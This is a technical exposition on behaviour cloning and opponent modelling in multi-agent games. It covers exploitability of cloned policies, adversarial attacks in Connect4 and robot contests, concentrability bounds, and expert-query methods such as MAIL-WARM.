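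In the maze, the discount factor is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. When player 2 heads for 16, the real player 1 heads for 4 and the clone heads for 64. The first sum is still zero while player 1 is on its way to 4, because in the formula the clone takes over after each step, and it would turn round and leave player 2 to collect 16. The two actions differ in value only when player 1 steps onto the exit. The real action then gives player 2 −4 and the clone's gives it 16, so the first sum is −20. The second sum carries this back to the start, where the gap is also −20, because player 2 earned 16 in training and lost 4 against the real player 1.

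### Why the theorem covers every reward function

Let $\varepsilon$, written without a state, be the gap averaged over a game's possible starting states. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a given response policy, $\varepsilon$ is zero for every reward function if and only if the model matches the target agent in every state the response policy and the target agent can reach together.

One direction follows from the formula. If the model is right in all those states, the first sum is zero in each of them, so the total is zero.

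For the other direction, suppose the model and the target agent behave differently in some state that the real game reaches. For each action $b$ in that state, define a reward function that is 1 whenever the other player takes $b$ there and 0 otherwise. The return measures how often this happens, with later occurrences counting for less. If the model and the target agent produced the same return for every $b$, they would reach the state equally often, after discounting, and choose each action there in the same proportions. This contradicts the assumption, so at least one of these reward functions produces a gap.

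The theorem would be false without the phrase "for every reward function". When player 2 heads for 1, the clone walks towards 64 while the real player stays put, so the model is wrong from the first move. But the gap is zero, because player 2 earns a reward of 1 against both. A gap would appear if player 2 also earned a point for every step player 1 stood still. Errors can also cancel, so a clone that concedes too many goals on the left and too few on the right may still predict the final score correctly.

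In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) ask when an inaccurate model is good enough. They define two models as value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions, which assign a value to each state, if updating any of the functions by looking one step ahead under any of the policies gives the same result in both models. As the sets grow, fewer models are equivalent to the true one, and when they include all policies and all functions, only the true model is. The paper deals with environments that have a single decision-maker, but the idea also applies to training against a frozen clone, because the clone becomes part of the environment.

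The football team knows how matches are scored, so its clone only needs to be right for that reward function. The clone can be wrong about who takes the throw-ins if that never affects the score. However, fitting by maximum likelihood does not optimize for this kind of accuracy. Grimm and colleagues prove that when the available models are limited, the one with the highest likelihood may not be value equivalent to the true model even though another available model is.

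The clone's predictions also need to be accurate for more than one policy, because training compares many. In the maze, the clone correctly predicts what player 2 will earn by heading for 1, but training still selects heading for 16.

### The cost of staying within the data

The theorem suggests keeping the response policy in states where the model is right. If the model matches the target agent in every recorded state, and the real game never leaves those states, the gap is zero for any reward function. The learner can check the second condition by playing against the model, without access to the target agent. If the first condition holds, the two act alike until play leaves the recorded states, so if games against the model never leave them, games against the target agent won't either. With only ten recordings, the model will match the target agent's probabilities only roughly, but the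 learner can still see when a plan reaches states outside the recordings.

Much of offline reinforcement learning steers the learner away from actions that are missing from the data. BCQ uses a generative network to propose only actions that resemble recorded ones. CQL penalises high value estimates for other actions, and IQL learns its values without evaluating them. This makes sense for a learner without a simulator. It is less suitable for adversarial games, even when the learner stays close to the recorded data. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* (2024) warns that maximising reward against fixed opponents produces an overfitted policy.

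In the maze, staying within the data gave the worst result of all the policies that Wu and colleagues compared. The recordings show player 2 only heading for 256, so a policy that never leaves them must do the same. Such a policy lost 64 both in training and against the real player. Training predicted its loss exactly, but BC-First, which was trained to exploit the false weakness, lost only 4.

A learner that stays close to the data depends on how the target agent's earlier opponents played. If the football rival's ten opponents were all timid and all lost, the team would have to be timid too. Staying close to the data also treats every unrecorded state as equally dangerous, although some are safe however the target agent behaves. For example, player 2 can reach the exit worth 1 before player 1 can reach either of its own exits, and the learner can work this out from the maze alone.

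Leaving the data is worthwhile if the worst result of doing so is better than what the learner can get by staying within the data. Wu and colleagues call this a risk-free deviation. Going for 1 earns 1 in the worst case, going for 16 loses 4, and staying with the recorded plan loses 64. Constrained Self-Play turns this comparison into a training objective.

In football, the team cannot list everything the rival might do, so it has to estimate the worst case. It could train an opponent to beat each plan and see how badly the plan does, but if that opponent misses the best reply, the plan will look safer than it is.

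## How an adversary beats a cloned policy, and how to test for it

Suppose the football team fits a clone to ten recordings of last year's champions and has the clone play its matches. Any weakness an opponent finds in the clone is then real because the clone is the player, whereas the weaknesses BC-First finds in a clone may be false.

An opponent can look for weaknesses in the cloned policy by steering play into positions unlike those in the recorded games, even if that takes a poor move. It then has to avoid losing until the clone makes a serious mistake, and from that point it plays as well as it can.

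Suppose the recorded games are Tic-Tac-Toe between two perfect players, and crosses always opens in the top left corner. Noughts always replies in the centre, because any other reply loses against perfect play. Now an adversary plays noughts against a clone of crosses and takes the top middle square instead. The clone could force a win, for example by taking the centre. But the recordings contain no such position, and the clone might take the top right corner, which gives up the forced win. Noughts then takes the centre and threatens to complete the middle column. The clone has to block in the bottom middle square, again without an example to copy, and it loses if it plays anywhere else.

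The adversary's first move turned a game that would be drawn under perfect play into one it should lose. If a win counts +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the move still raises the adversary's average score above that of a draw as long as the clone then loses more often than it wins. A perfect opponent would take the centre every time, the clone would follow the recordings, and every game would end in a draw. A clone of a strong player can therefore look flawless against the strongest opponents and still lose to weaker ones.

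### The attack in Connect4

Viano and colleagues tried this kind of attack in Connect4, where two players drop discs into the seven columns of an upright board and the first to line up four of their own wins. The player who moves first can force a win, and a solver, a program that works out the result of perfect play from any position, can show how.

The researchers used the solver as the expert and trained two policies to move first. One was an ordinary clone of expert play. The other learned to copy the solver's replies after an exploring opponent had steered the game into unfamiliar positions.

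Connect4 has over four trillion possible positions, too many to compute the exact best response to either policy. Viano and colleagues instead wrote an adversary that uses the solver's scores. Because the first player can force a win, the adversary begins every game in a lost position, where the solver's usual moves would only delay defeat. It therefore picks at random among inferior moves, excluding any that would let the learner win on its next turn. In theory, these moves don't change the result, since the adversary is already losing, and they lead to positions that perfect players would not reach. The adversary switches to perfect play as soon as a mistake by the learner gives it a winning position.

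The researchers also tested both policies against five versions of the solver, each choosing its moves with more noise than the last. They report the entropy of each version's choices, which measures how unpredictable those choices are. The table converts each entropy into the number of equally likely moves that would be just as unpredictable. A player choosing among all seven columns at random would score 7.

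| Opponent | Equivalent number of equally likely moves | Share of games the clone won | Share won by the policy trained on the solver's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | not reported | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Noise level 1 | 2.6 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Noise level 2 | 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Noise level 3 | 4.3 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Noise level 4 | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Noise level 5 | 5.4 | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The clone won no games against the adversary, but it also won none against the least noisy solver, which does not target the clone's weaknesses. An opponent that strays from perfect play by accident seems to be enough to beat the clone, provided it can punish the mistakes that follow. The noisier opponents stray more often but punish fewer mistakes, which probably explains why the clone does better against them. Even so, it won only about half its games against a nearly random opponent, despite starting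 each one with a forced win.

These figures count only wins, so some of the other games may have been draws, but a draw is still a failure for a player who could have forced a win. A shortage of recordings probably doesn't explain these results, because Viano and colleagues describe a training schedule for their Connect4 networks that allows for datasets of more than 500,000 games.

The policy trained on the solver's replies did much better, but it still failed to win in 79% of its games against the adversary. That adversary is stronger than most real ones would be. It did not have to learn anything, because it could use the solver to check at every move whether it was winning, which nobody can do in football.

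### Small games with an exact answer

In smaller games, a researcher can compute exploitability exactly instead of relying on an adversary. Tic-Tac-Toe, for example, has only 765 legal positions if rotations and reflections count as the same. Viano and colleagues found that a neural network clone of perfect Tic-Tac-Toe players was still exploitable. In their experiments, the clone stopped being exploitable when it also copied the expert's replies in positions that an exploring opponent had reached.

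Their other small game takes place on a three-by-three grid. Two players start equally far from a goal in the top right corner, and each can move up, down, left or right. The first to arrive earns 1 and the other loses 1. The players can't share a square, so there are 9 × 8 = 72 possible arrangements. The researchers computed several equilibria, mixed them to vary the play, and trained clones on between 10 and 500 recorded games.

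They compared three ways of describing the game to the clone, known as feature sets:

- The tabular features have a separate entry for every combination of arrangement and action, 288 in all. Nothing the clone learns in one arrangement affects its behaviour in another.
- The relational features consist of 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the goal lies to the north-east or the opponent is next to the player. With four actions, this makes 80 features. Arrangements that share these facts look alike to the clone.
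- The last version is a small neural network with 262 parameters, which takes the players' positions as input and learns its own features.

With the tabular and relational features, the clone fitted its training data perfectly and stayed exploitable. With the network, exploitability fell to zero.

We would expect the tabular result from the missing terms in the cloning loss. The network shows that a clone can sometimes guess correctly what to do in unvisited arrangements. The relational features also carry information from one arrangement to another, but they were not enough. A perfect fit to the recordings did not distinguish the features that worked from those that failed. Using a neural network does not solve the problem in general either, because the clones that failed in Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4 were also neural networks.

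### Copying the victim in order to attack it

An attacker without a solver can instead learn to predict its victim. Adam Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries by reinforcement learning against a fixed victim. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022) extended this line of work by adding an imitator, a network that copies the victim.

The attacker alternates between updating the imitator on new games played against the victim and training the adversary to maximize its own reward minus the victim's. The adversary's input is the current state and the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action.

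The imitator learns through generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. A second network learns to distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the victim's, and the imitator changes until the two are hard to tell apart. GAIL usually needs many examples, which the attacker lacks early on. A stronger version therefore trains the imitator to reduce the adversary's reward as well as to resemble the victim.

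Bui and colleagues tested the attack in four simulated contests between robots with humanlike or antlike bodies. The victims were agents that other researchers had trained at length. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games each opponent won against the same victim.

| Game | Ordinary opponent | Attack from 2020, no imitator | Attack from 2021, no imitator | With imitator | With stronger imitator |
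|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick And Defend | 28 | 48 | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 | 56 | 68 | 58 | 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 | 22 | 36 | 73 | 72 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The imitator helped a lot in Sumo Humans and a little in Kick And Defend, but it did not improve on the 2021 attack in You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Ants, every trained adversary won less often than the ordinary opponent. The victim there can easily get a draw by jumping to the ground before the two touch, and training moved the adversaries towards draws. If we count draws as well as wins, the 2021 attack and the basic imitator both reached 81%, and the ordinary opponent reached 56%.

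To test whether the imitator's predictions mattered, Bui and colleagues hid the victim from the adversary and left only the predictions. In Sumo Humans, the two adversaries with imitators still won 69% and 66% of their games, while the two earlier attacks fell to 0% and 1%, so the predictions carried useful information. But the imitator still received the full state, so its output may have revealed where the victim was as well as what it would do next. In Kick And Defend, every method, even those without an imitator, has the same published win rate whether or not the adversary can see the victim, so we can learn little about that game from the comparison.

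This attacker could play against the victim as often as it liked, so whenever the adversary reached new states, the imitator received examples of how the victim behaved there. Bui and colleagues also prove that an imitator trained alongside one adversary performs almost as well alongside another if the two adversaries choose nearly the same actions in every state. The guarantee is loose because the bound contains a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

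An attacker with only ten recordings of its victim would have the same problem as a learner using BC-First. The experiments do not show how often an attack prepared from a few recordings would succeed. But if the victim is itself a clone, an attacker may be able to obtain the recordings it was trained on. The football team's opponents could watch the same ten matches of the champions, see which positions never arise and steer towards those.

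### Testing a policy by attacking it

The football team can run this kind of attack on its clone before anyone else does. The team freezes the clone, puts it in the simulator and trains an adversary to beat it, just as BC-First trains a response policy.

Once training ends, the team freezes the adversary as well and measures its win rate in new matches. The best win rate seen during training tends to be too high, because the optimizer's curse applies to adversaries too. With a thousand new matches, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The clone should also play a thousand matches against ordinary opponents, so the team can see how much worse it does under attack. Draws should be counted separately, given what happened in Sumo Ants.

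*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general measure of this kind. The adversary learns its response by combining reinforcement learning with search, which looks ahead at possible continuations. In small games, where the exact value can be computed, the estimates converged to that value. In large games, the adversary learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent. AlphaZero learns by self-play, without recordings of other players, so a successful attack on a cloned policy doesn't prove that gaps in its dataset are to blame.

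To find out why the clone loses, the team needs to know where in each match it started to lose. In Connect4, the solver can identify the losing move. In football, the team can restart the simulator from successive points in a lost match, play on many times from each, and see where the clone's results drop. The team can then check whether the recordings contain states similar to those where the clone started to lose.

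If most of the losses begin after the adversary crowds the left, and this never happens in the champions' recorded matches, more recordings of the same kind won't help. If the losses begin in well-recorded states, the clone may fit the champions badly, or the champions may have the same weakness. The team can compare the clone's actions with the recorded ones in those states to help tell which.

How much a successful attack matters depends on the policy's opponents. Some exploitability can be acceptable in a single match against a fixed rival, but it is a much more serious problem over a whole season against teams that can study the policy.

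### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack proves that the policy can be beaten, but if the attack fails, the policy may be strong or the adversary may not have found a winning plan.

Let $\pi$ be the frozen policy in a zero-sum game, and let $v$ be the value of the game. The most that $\pi$ can fall short of this value is

$$E(\pi) = v - \min_{\rho} J(\pi, \rho)$$

where $\rho$ runs over every policy the other side could use. A trained adversary $\hat\rho$ is only one of these policies, so $J(\pi, \hat\rho)$ cannot be below the minimum. It follows that

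$$v - J(\pi, \hat\rho) \le E(\pi)$$

The measured loss is therefore a lower bound on the worst loss, apart from sampling error. In Connect4, with the same scoring as before, the value for the first player is 1. The clone never beat the adversary, so its average result was at most 0 and its worst-case shortfall is at least 1. The other policy won 21% of its games, so its average was at most 0.21 and its shortfall is at least 0.79. Better adversaries might raise both bounds, to at most 2.

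In Sumo Humans, the victim was the same in every column of the table, but how often it lost depended heavily on the attack. A tester who tried only the 2020 attack would have seen the victim lose 22% of its games, even though another adversary could beat it 73% of the time. Nobody knows whether a better adversary could win more often than that.

Surviving an attack after training against it is weak evidence of robustness too. After Bui and colleagues retrained the Kick And Defend victim against a mixture of its ordinary opponent and the 2020 adversary, it won only 31% of its games against their strongest adversary. When they used the 2021 adversary in retraining instead, it won 52%.

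Some weaknesses are hard to find because they require an exact sequence of moves. Viano and colleagues built a chain game with two actions per move, where an opponent can exploit the learner only after one particular sequence. By their calculation, a player choosing at random would need 128 attempts on average to reach the crucial state. If a weakness required 20 correct choices in a row, the average would be about a million attempts. A method that rewarded visiting unfamiliar states reached the crucial state in their experiment, although random exploration worked just as well on a small grid.

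A tester can make a failed attack more informative by repeating it with different methods, random starting points and longer training. The tester can also check whether the adversary is able to find a known weakness. For example, the football team could alter a copy of the clone so that it stops defending after a particular sequence of passes. If the adversary doesn't discover this, its failure against the original clone is very weak evidence that the original is robust.

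### Calculating a bound instead

*Matching Multiple Experts* shows that it can be hard to skip the attack and calculate exploitability from how closely the clone matches the recorded players. The paper measures error by comparing how often the learned policies and the experts reach each state and take each action there. It proves that computing the lowest exploitability any set of policies could have for a given amount of error is PPAD-hard, even for a game in which two players move once and all the payoffs are known. PPAD is a class of problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium, and nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of them.

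The theorem concerns the best case over all policies with the same error, so computing the exploitability of one particular policy isn't necessarily as hard. When the game is known and the policy is frozen, finding the best response is a single-agent problem that can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states. This is easy for Tic-Tac-Toe, but Connect4 has too many states.

A safety guarantee would need an upper bound on exploitability. The same paper gives one that is easy to compute, but it requires each recorded player's policy to be the best choice whatever the others do. Few competitive games meet this condition, because the best attack usually depends on how the other side defends. The bound can also be too loose to help. Suppose there are two players, the discount factor is 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and each clone's action probabilities differ from its expert's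 by a total of 0.01 in an average state. The bound is then 400, although no player could gain more than 200.

Without a simulator, a learner cannot run the attack in the real game. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* points out that a fixed dataset may cover only a small part of a game, which generally makes it infeasible even to verify that a proposed solution is an equilibrium. Verification requires knowing what players would earn from deviations that may not appear in the data. To evaluate their own solutions to a bargaining game, the researchers trained best responses in the true game rather than from the dataset.

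The football team has a simulator and a full copy of its own policy, so it can attack that policy for as long as its computing budget allows.

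## How much recorded play is enough

Attacking a finished clone shows how badly it can lose. The football team also wants to know how many recordings it needs before relying on a clone. That number depends on whether the clone only has to score as well as the champions did or also has to withstand opponents who look for its weaknesses.

### Value gap and Nash gap

The value gap is the amount by which the copied policies score worse than the originals when everyone plays as copied. The Nash gap is what a player could gain by doing something else. If $V_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s average return when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi^E$ is the experts' joint policy, then

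$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \big(V_i(\pi^E) - V_i(\pi)\big)$$

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \Big(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\Big)$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$.

To measure cloning error in a state, add up the absolute differences between the clone's action probabilities and the expert's. If the expert passes 80% of the time and shoots 20%, and the clone passes 70% and shoots 30%, the error is 0.2. The maximum is 2, when the clone never does anything the expert would do. Let $\bar e$ be the average error over the states in the experts' own games, for whichever player the clone copies worst. *Matching Multiple Experts* gives a standard result for $n$ players with rewards between −1 and 1:

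$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) \le \frac{n\,\bar e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and an average error of 0.01, the value gap is at most 2, out of a possible 20. The bound approaches zero as the error does.

The Nash gap has no such bound in general. Suppose an ordinary opponent averages −0.5 against both the champions and their clone, so the value gap is zero. An opponent that crowds the left would average −0.8 against the champions but 0.4 against the clone. Switching from ordinary play to crowding the left would therefore lose 0.3 against the champions but gain 0.9 against the clone. The clone does 1.2 worse than the champions against crowding, and recordings of ordinary matches contain no information about that difference.

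*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of breakdown to explain why a small value gap does not imply a small Nash gap. In its example, a navigation app learns to recommend routes from an earlier version's recommendations. If every driver obeys, the app only has to copy what the earlier version recommended in the traffic that resulted. If some drivers may ignore it, the app also has to know what the earlier version would have recommended in the traffic those drivers would cause.

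A Nash gap of zero also doesn't guarantee that the copies score as well as the experts. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the experts play A and the copies play B, neither copy gains by switching alone, so the Nash gap is zero, but each copy scores 1 less than each expert did.

### Identical in every recorded state

Tang and colleagues construct a game in which a copy matches the experts perfectly in every state they visit but still has a large Nash gap. The two players always receive the same reward, and each has three actions. At the start, both experts choose their first action, which leads to a path where the reward is always zero. If player 1 chooses its second action instead, the players reach a junction. If player 1 then chooses its second action again and player 2 chooses its first, they enter a path with a reward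 of 1 at every step.

At the junction, the expert player 2 chooses its third action, which keeps player 1 off the rewarding path. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by deviating, and the experts are in equilibrium. The copy of player 2 differs only at the junction, where it chooses its first action. In a game of 100 steps, player 1 can now earn 98 by deviating, since reaching the path takes two steps. The experts never visit the junction, so the copy matches their recorded play exactly, however many games are recorded.

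Because the players share their rewards, this deviation would help player 2. Freihaut and colleagues built a zero-sum version of the game. They also changed the transitions, because a learner that knows the transition probabilities in the original game can work out how to return from an unrecorded state to the recorded path. In the zero-sum version, each pair of actions at the critical point leads to a different state, so this knowledge does not help.

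### The concentrability coefficient

To write the concentrability coefficient in symbols, let $d_{\text{data}}(s)$ be the share of recorded play in state $s$, and $d_{\text{dev}}(s)$ the share after one player deviates while the other continues to play as the expert would. The coefficient is

$$C = \max_s \frac{d_{\text{dev}}(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)}$$

with the maximum also taken over the deviations under consideration.

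Suppose a state fills 0.1% of the recorded play and 50% of play after a deviation. The ratio is 0.5/0.001 = 500. If the clone is completely wrong in that state and perfect everywhere else, its average error on the data is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, which looks excellent. After the deviation, its average error is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. In general, if $e(s)$ is the error in state $s$,

$$\sum_s d_{\text{dev}}(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C \sum_s d_{\text{data}}(s)\,e(s)$$

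because no state's share of play grows by more than a factor of $C$. Here the two sides are equal, since 500 × 0.002 = 1.0. If the state never appears in the data, $C$ is infinite and the inequality gives no protection.

The value of $C$ depends on which deviations we count. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows with a three-state game that counting only best responses to the experts is not enough. Player 2 first chooses between a quiet state, where nothing happens, and a contest that player 1 wins on average if both play well. An expert player 2 always chooses the quiet state, so the recordings never show how player 1 handles the contest, and they leave the play of player 1's clone there undetermined. Entering the contest would be a mistake against the expert, but it can be profitable against the clone, like the noughts player's top-middle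 move in Tic-Tac-Toe.

The coefficient that matters is therefore $C_{\max}$, which takes into account the best responses to every policy a clone might learn. In the three-state game, the coefficient for the experts' own best responses is small, but $C_{\max}$ is infinite. For any method without queries, there is provably a game like this in which the Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$, where $H$ is the number of steps, however many recordings the learner has. With 61 steps, the gap is at least 1.

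### How many recordings the theorems require

For an ordinary clone with a separate entry for each state, the earlier paper by Freihaut and colleagues gives an explicit bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{Nash gap} \;\le\; C\,\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S A \log^2(2S/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the larger player's number of actions and $N$ the number of recorded games. Here $C$ adds one ratio for each player and considers best responses to the clones.

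Suppose there are 100 states and 4 actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and we want 95% confidence. Even if a deviation left play in exactly the same states, so that each ratio was 1 and $C$ was 2, the theorem would require about 70 billion games to guarantee a Nash gap of 1. Real clones surely need far fewer, so the number itself is of little use.

How the required number of games grows is more informative than the number itself. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many games, and multiplying the coefficient by 20 takes 400 times as many.

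Freihaut and colleagues prove in the later paper that any method without queries depends on coverage in the worst case, needing at least on the order of $C_{\max}/g^2$ samples to reach a Nash gap of $g$. The proof uses two versions of the three-state game. In both, the contest is a form of matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The payoffs, and therefore the right way to play, differ slightly between the versions. Telling the versions apart takes about $1/g^2$ observations of the contest. If only one in $C_{\max}$ samples comes from the contest, the learner needs about $C_{\max}/g^2$ samples in total. With $g = 0.1$ and $C_{\max} = 500$, that is about 100 × 500 = 50,000 samples, leaving out constants.

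The upper bound for cloning also grows as $1/g^2$, so no method that uses recordings alone can improve on that rate. The coefficient is squared in the upper bound but not in the lower one, so when it is 500, the bounds differ by a factor of 500, in addition to factors for the size of the game. The lower bound applies to the hardest games, and some games with poor coverage may be much easier.

Using these results as a test requires calculating $C_{\max}$, which the researchers describe as challenging even on their three-by-three grid. $C_{\max}$ depends on how the experts behave after deviations, which the data don't include.

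### Features that treat similar states alike

The three-state game is hopeless partly because no recorded state resembles the contest. Viano and colleagues study games where states have known features, and a player's rewards and transition probabilities, averaged over the other expert's actions, are linear in those features. They replace $C_{\max}$ with a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the feature combinations that arise after a deviation.

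Ignoring actions, suppose each state belongs to one of several groups, and the features reveal only the group. If group $k$ fills a share $p_k$ of the data and $q_k$ of play after the deviation, the feature coefficient is

$$C_\varphi = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{q_k^2}{p_k}}$$

One state fills 0.1% of the data but 50% of play after a deviation. With all other states in a second group, the sum is 0.25/0.001 + 0.25/0.999, or about 250, so the coefficient is about 15.8. The rare state might be a crowded left wing that has the same features as a crowded right wing. If the two together fill 10% of the data, the sum falls to 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.9, or about 2.8, and the coefficient to about 1.7. The number of recordings in Viano and colleagues' bound grows with the square of the coefficient, so grouping the wings reduces that number by a factor of about 90.

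The calculation is valid only if the rival treats both wings alike. If the rival's left back is slow, the clone will make confident but wrong predictions. Giving every state identical features would reduce the coefficient to 1, its lowest possible value, but the model could not then distinguish a corner from a kick-off. Viano and colleagues therefore recommend the features with the lowest coefficient among those that can still describe the game and the experts' play. Such features are hard to find, as the failure of the relational features on the grid showed.

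A choice of features, like a prior, is an assumption that doesn't come from the data. The theorem shows how much less data is needed if that assumption is correct, but it gives no way to check the assumption using the recordings.

### Experts with dominant strategies

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative whatever the other players do. Bidding one's true valuation in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid is a textbook example. If every recorded player follows one, cloning is safe without any condition on coverage, because the easily computed bound from *Matching Multiple Experts* applies:

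$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) \le \frac{2n\,\bar e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is only twice the bound on the value gap.

Dominance helps because the original expert's policy remains a best response when the other players are clones. In most games, an error in a clone can change its opponent's best response and lead play into unrecorded states. Under dominance, the Nash gap is the difference in a player's return between following the expert's policy and following its clone, while everyone else plays as a clone. The proof compares both returns with the player's return when everyone follows the expert policies. Replacing experts with clones changes that return by an amount that depends only on errors in the states the experts visited, which the recordings cover.

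With two players and a discount factor of 0.9, an average error of 0.0025 over the experts' play guarantees a Nash gap of at most 1. The guarantee assumes this error is known, but the learner has to estimate it from a limited number of recordings. Held-out games are useful evidence for the estimate because the error is averaged over the kind of states the recordings contain.

Outside this case, small errors can matter a lot. The same paper describes a game in which the other player's best response changes completely in every state, although the clone is wrong in only one. That state makes up so little of the experts' discounted play that the average error can be as small as we like. The paper extends the bound to such games by adding a term $\delta(\bar e)$ to $2n\bar e$ in the numerator, where $\delta(\bar e)$ limits how far a best response can move when the clones' average error is $\bar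 e$. This term is zero with dominant strategies and at most 2. The bound is useful for a particular game if we can show that best responses change smoothly, and regularising the game to encourage varied play may make this easier.

### Reweighting the recordings

Tang and colleagues propose MALICE for learners that have only recordings and BLADES for learners that can question the expert. MALICE assumes that every state occurs in the experts' play. In each round, it simulates every possible deviation against the current clone and records how often each state arises. It then refits the clone, weighting each recorded state by its share of play after the deviation divided by its share of the experts' play. It judges the clone by the deviation that gives the largest weighted error. A state that makes up 0.1% of the data and 50% of play after a deviation gets a weight of 500, so the error of 0.002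 now counts as 1.0.

Without reweighting, the bound on the Nash gap is proportional to $\bar e\,u H/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the rarest state's share of the data, $H$ is the number of steps and $u$ limits how much the experts can lose from a single step. If reaching a state takes 20 consecutive choices, each of which the experts make half the time, $1/\beta$ is at least about a million.

MALICE's bound has no $\beta$, but the improvement is smaller than it looks, because $\bar e$ is now the weighted error. In the example, with $u = 1$, $H = 100$ and $\beta = 0.001$, the ordinary bound is proportional to 200 and MALICE's to 100.

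Reweighting can make a neural network use more of its capacity on the states that matter. It makes no difference to a clone with a separate entry for each state, because that clone already matches the recorded action frequencies in each one. Reweighting also adds no observations, so a state that appears once in ten recordings still provides only one example, however large its weight.

### Asking the expert

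To obtain the missing examples, BLADES starts with an ordinary clone and plays every possible deviation against it. It queries the expert for its action in each state these games reach, adds the answers to the dataset and refits the clone. It then repeats this process, because the changed clone may lead play to different states. BLADES minimises errors in the states that deviations reach, so its bound needs no assumption about the original recordings.

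Both methods loop over every deviation, which makes them impractical. On the grid with 72 arrangements and four actions, one player has $4^{72}$ deterministic policies, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Tang and colleagues left practical versions to later work.

Freihaut and colleagues replaced the loop with a search for informative opponents. Their MAIL-BRO algorithm must be given a best response to the current clone, and it queries the expert in the states that this opponent leads to. MURMAIL instead trains its own opponent to reach the states where the clone and the expert disagree most. Their later paper introduced MAIL-WARM, which finishes exploring before it starts cloning.

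| Method | Queries the expert | Expert data needed for a Nash gap of $g$ grows as | To halve $g$, multiply the data by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | no | $C_{\max}^2/g^2$ | 4 |
| MAIL-BRO | yes | $1/g^4$ | 16 |
| MURMAIL | yes | $1/g^8$ | 256 |
| MAIL-WARM | yes | $1/g^2$ | 4 |

MAIL-WARM works as follows:

1. The expert plays as player 2 throughout, so player 1 faces a problem with a single decision-maker.
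2. For each state and each step of the game, the algorithm gives player 1 an artificial reward for being in that state at that step. It trains player 1 to earn the reward and keeps all the policies from training. A grid game of ten steps needs 72 × 10 = 720 of these training problems.
3. The algorithm repeatedly picks one of the saved policies at random, plays it against the expert and records the expert's actions.
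4. It fits a clone of player 2 to those actions by ordinary behaviour cloning.
5. It exchanges the roles and does the same for player 1.

The saved policies reach every state that any player could reach with reasonable probability against the expert. For those states, the ratio of a deviating player's visits to visits in the data is at most $2SAH$, where $A$ is the exploring player's number of actions. This limit is 5,760 for the ten-step grid game. That is large, but it holds regardless of which states the experts would visit by themselves. With data from the experts' play alone, the ratio could be infinite. The algorithm can neglect states that are very hard to reach because they have little effect on the Nash gap.

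Viano and colleagues reward the exploring player for reaching combinations of features that are still rare in the data, because Connect4 has too many states to train a separate policy to reach each one. Their bound on the number of queries depends on the fourth power of the number of features, and not on the number of states. Replacing the grid's 288 tabular features with the 80 relational ones would make that factor about 168 times smaller, and the researchers did observe faster learning. For Connect4, they used the last layer of a neural network as the features, which produced the policy that did much better than the clone against the solver-based adversary.

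Queries are easy when the expert is a program that the learner can run, such as the solvers for Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4. They are also easy for a developer who wants a faster copy of their own slow program. A human expert may be willing to answer only a limited number of queries, and what people say they would do in an imagined position may differ from what they do in a match.

MAIL-WARM would need the rival to play thousands of practice matches against deliberately strange opponents, but the football team can't question its rival at all.

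### What carries over to opponent modelling

These theorems are about copying players in equilibrium and then letting the copies face anyone. In BC-First, the clone never plays a real match and only has to predict the target agent against one response policy $\pi$. The relevant coefficient is therefore

$$C_\pi = \max_s \frac{d_{\pi,\pi_B}(s)}{d_{\text{data}}(s)}$$

where the numerator is the share of play in state $s$ when the response policy meets the target agent. Let $\bar e$ now be the opponent model's average error on the target agent's recorded play. With rewards between −1 and 1, an error of $e(s)$ in one state changes the expected return from there by at most $e(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Adding these changes along the path of the real game, as in the formula for the gap between training and testing, gives

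$$|J(\pi,\pi_B) - J(\pi,\mu)| \;\le\; \frac{C_\pi\,\bar e}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With a discount factor of 0.9 and an average error of 0.002, a response policy that visits states in the same proportions as the data has a gap of at most 0.2. If $C_\pi$ is 500, the bound is 100, which is useless because returns in this game can differ by at most 20.

This requirement is weaker than covering every possible deviation, and the football team can influence it through its choice of response policy. But since training tends to steer the policy towards poorly covered states, the team has to check $C_\pi$ for its final policy or restrict training to keep the coefficient small.

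The result for dominant strategies is of little use here. If the football team had a dominant strategy, that strategy would be best against every rival, and the team would not need an opponent model.

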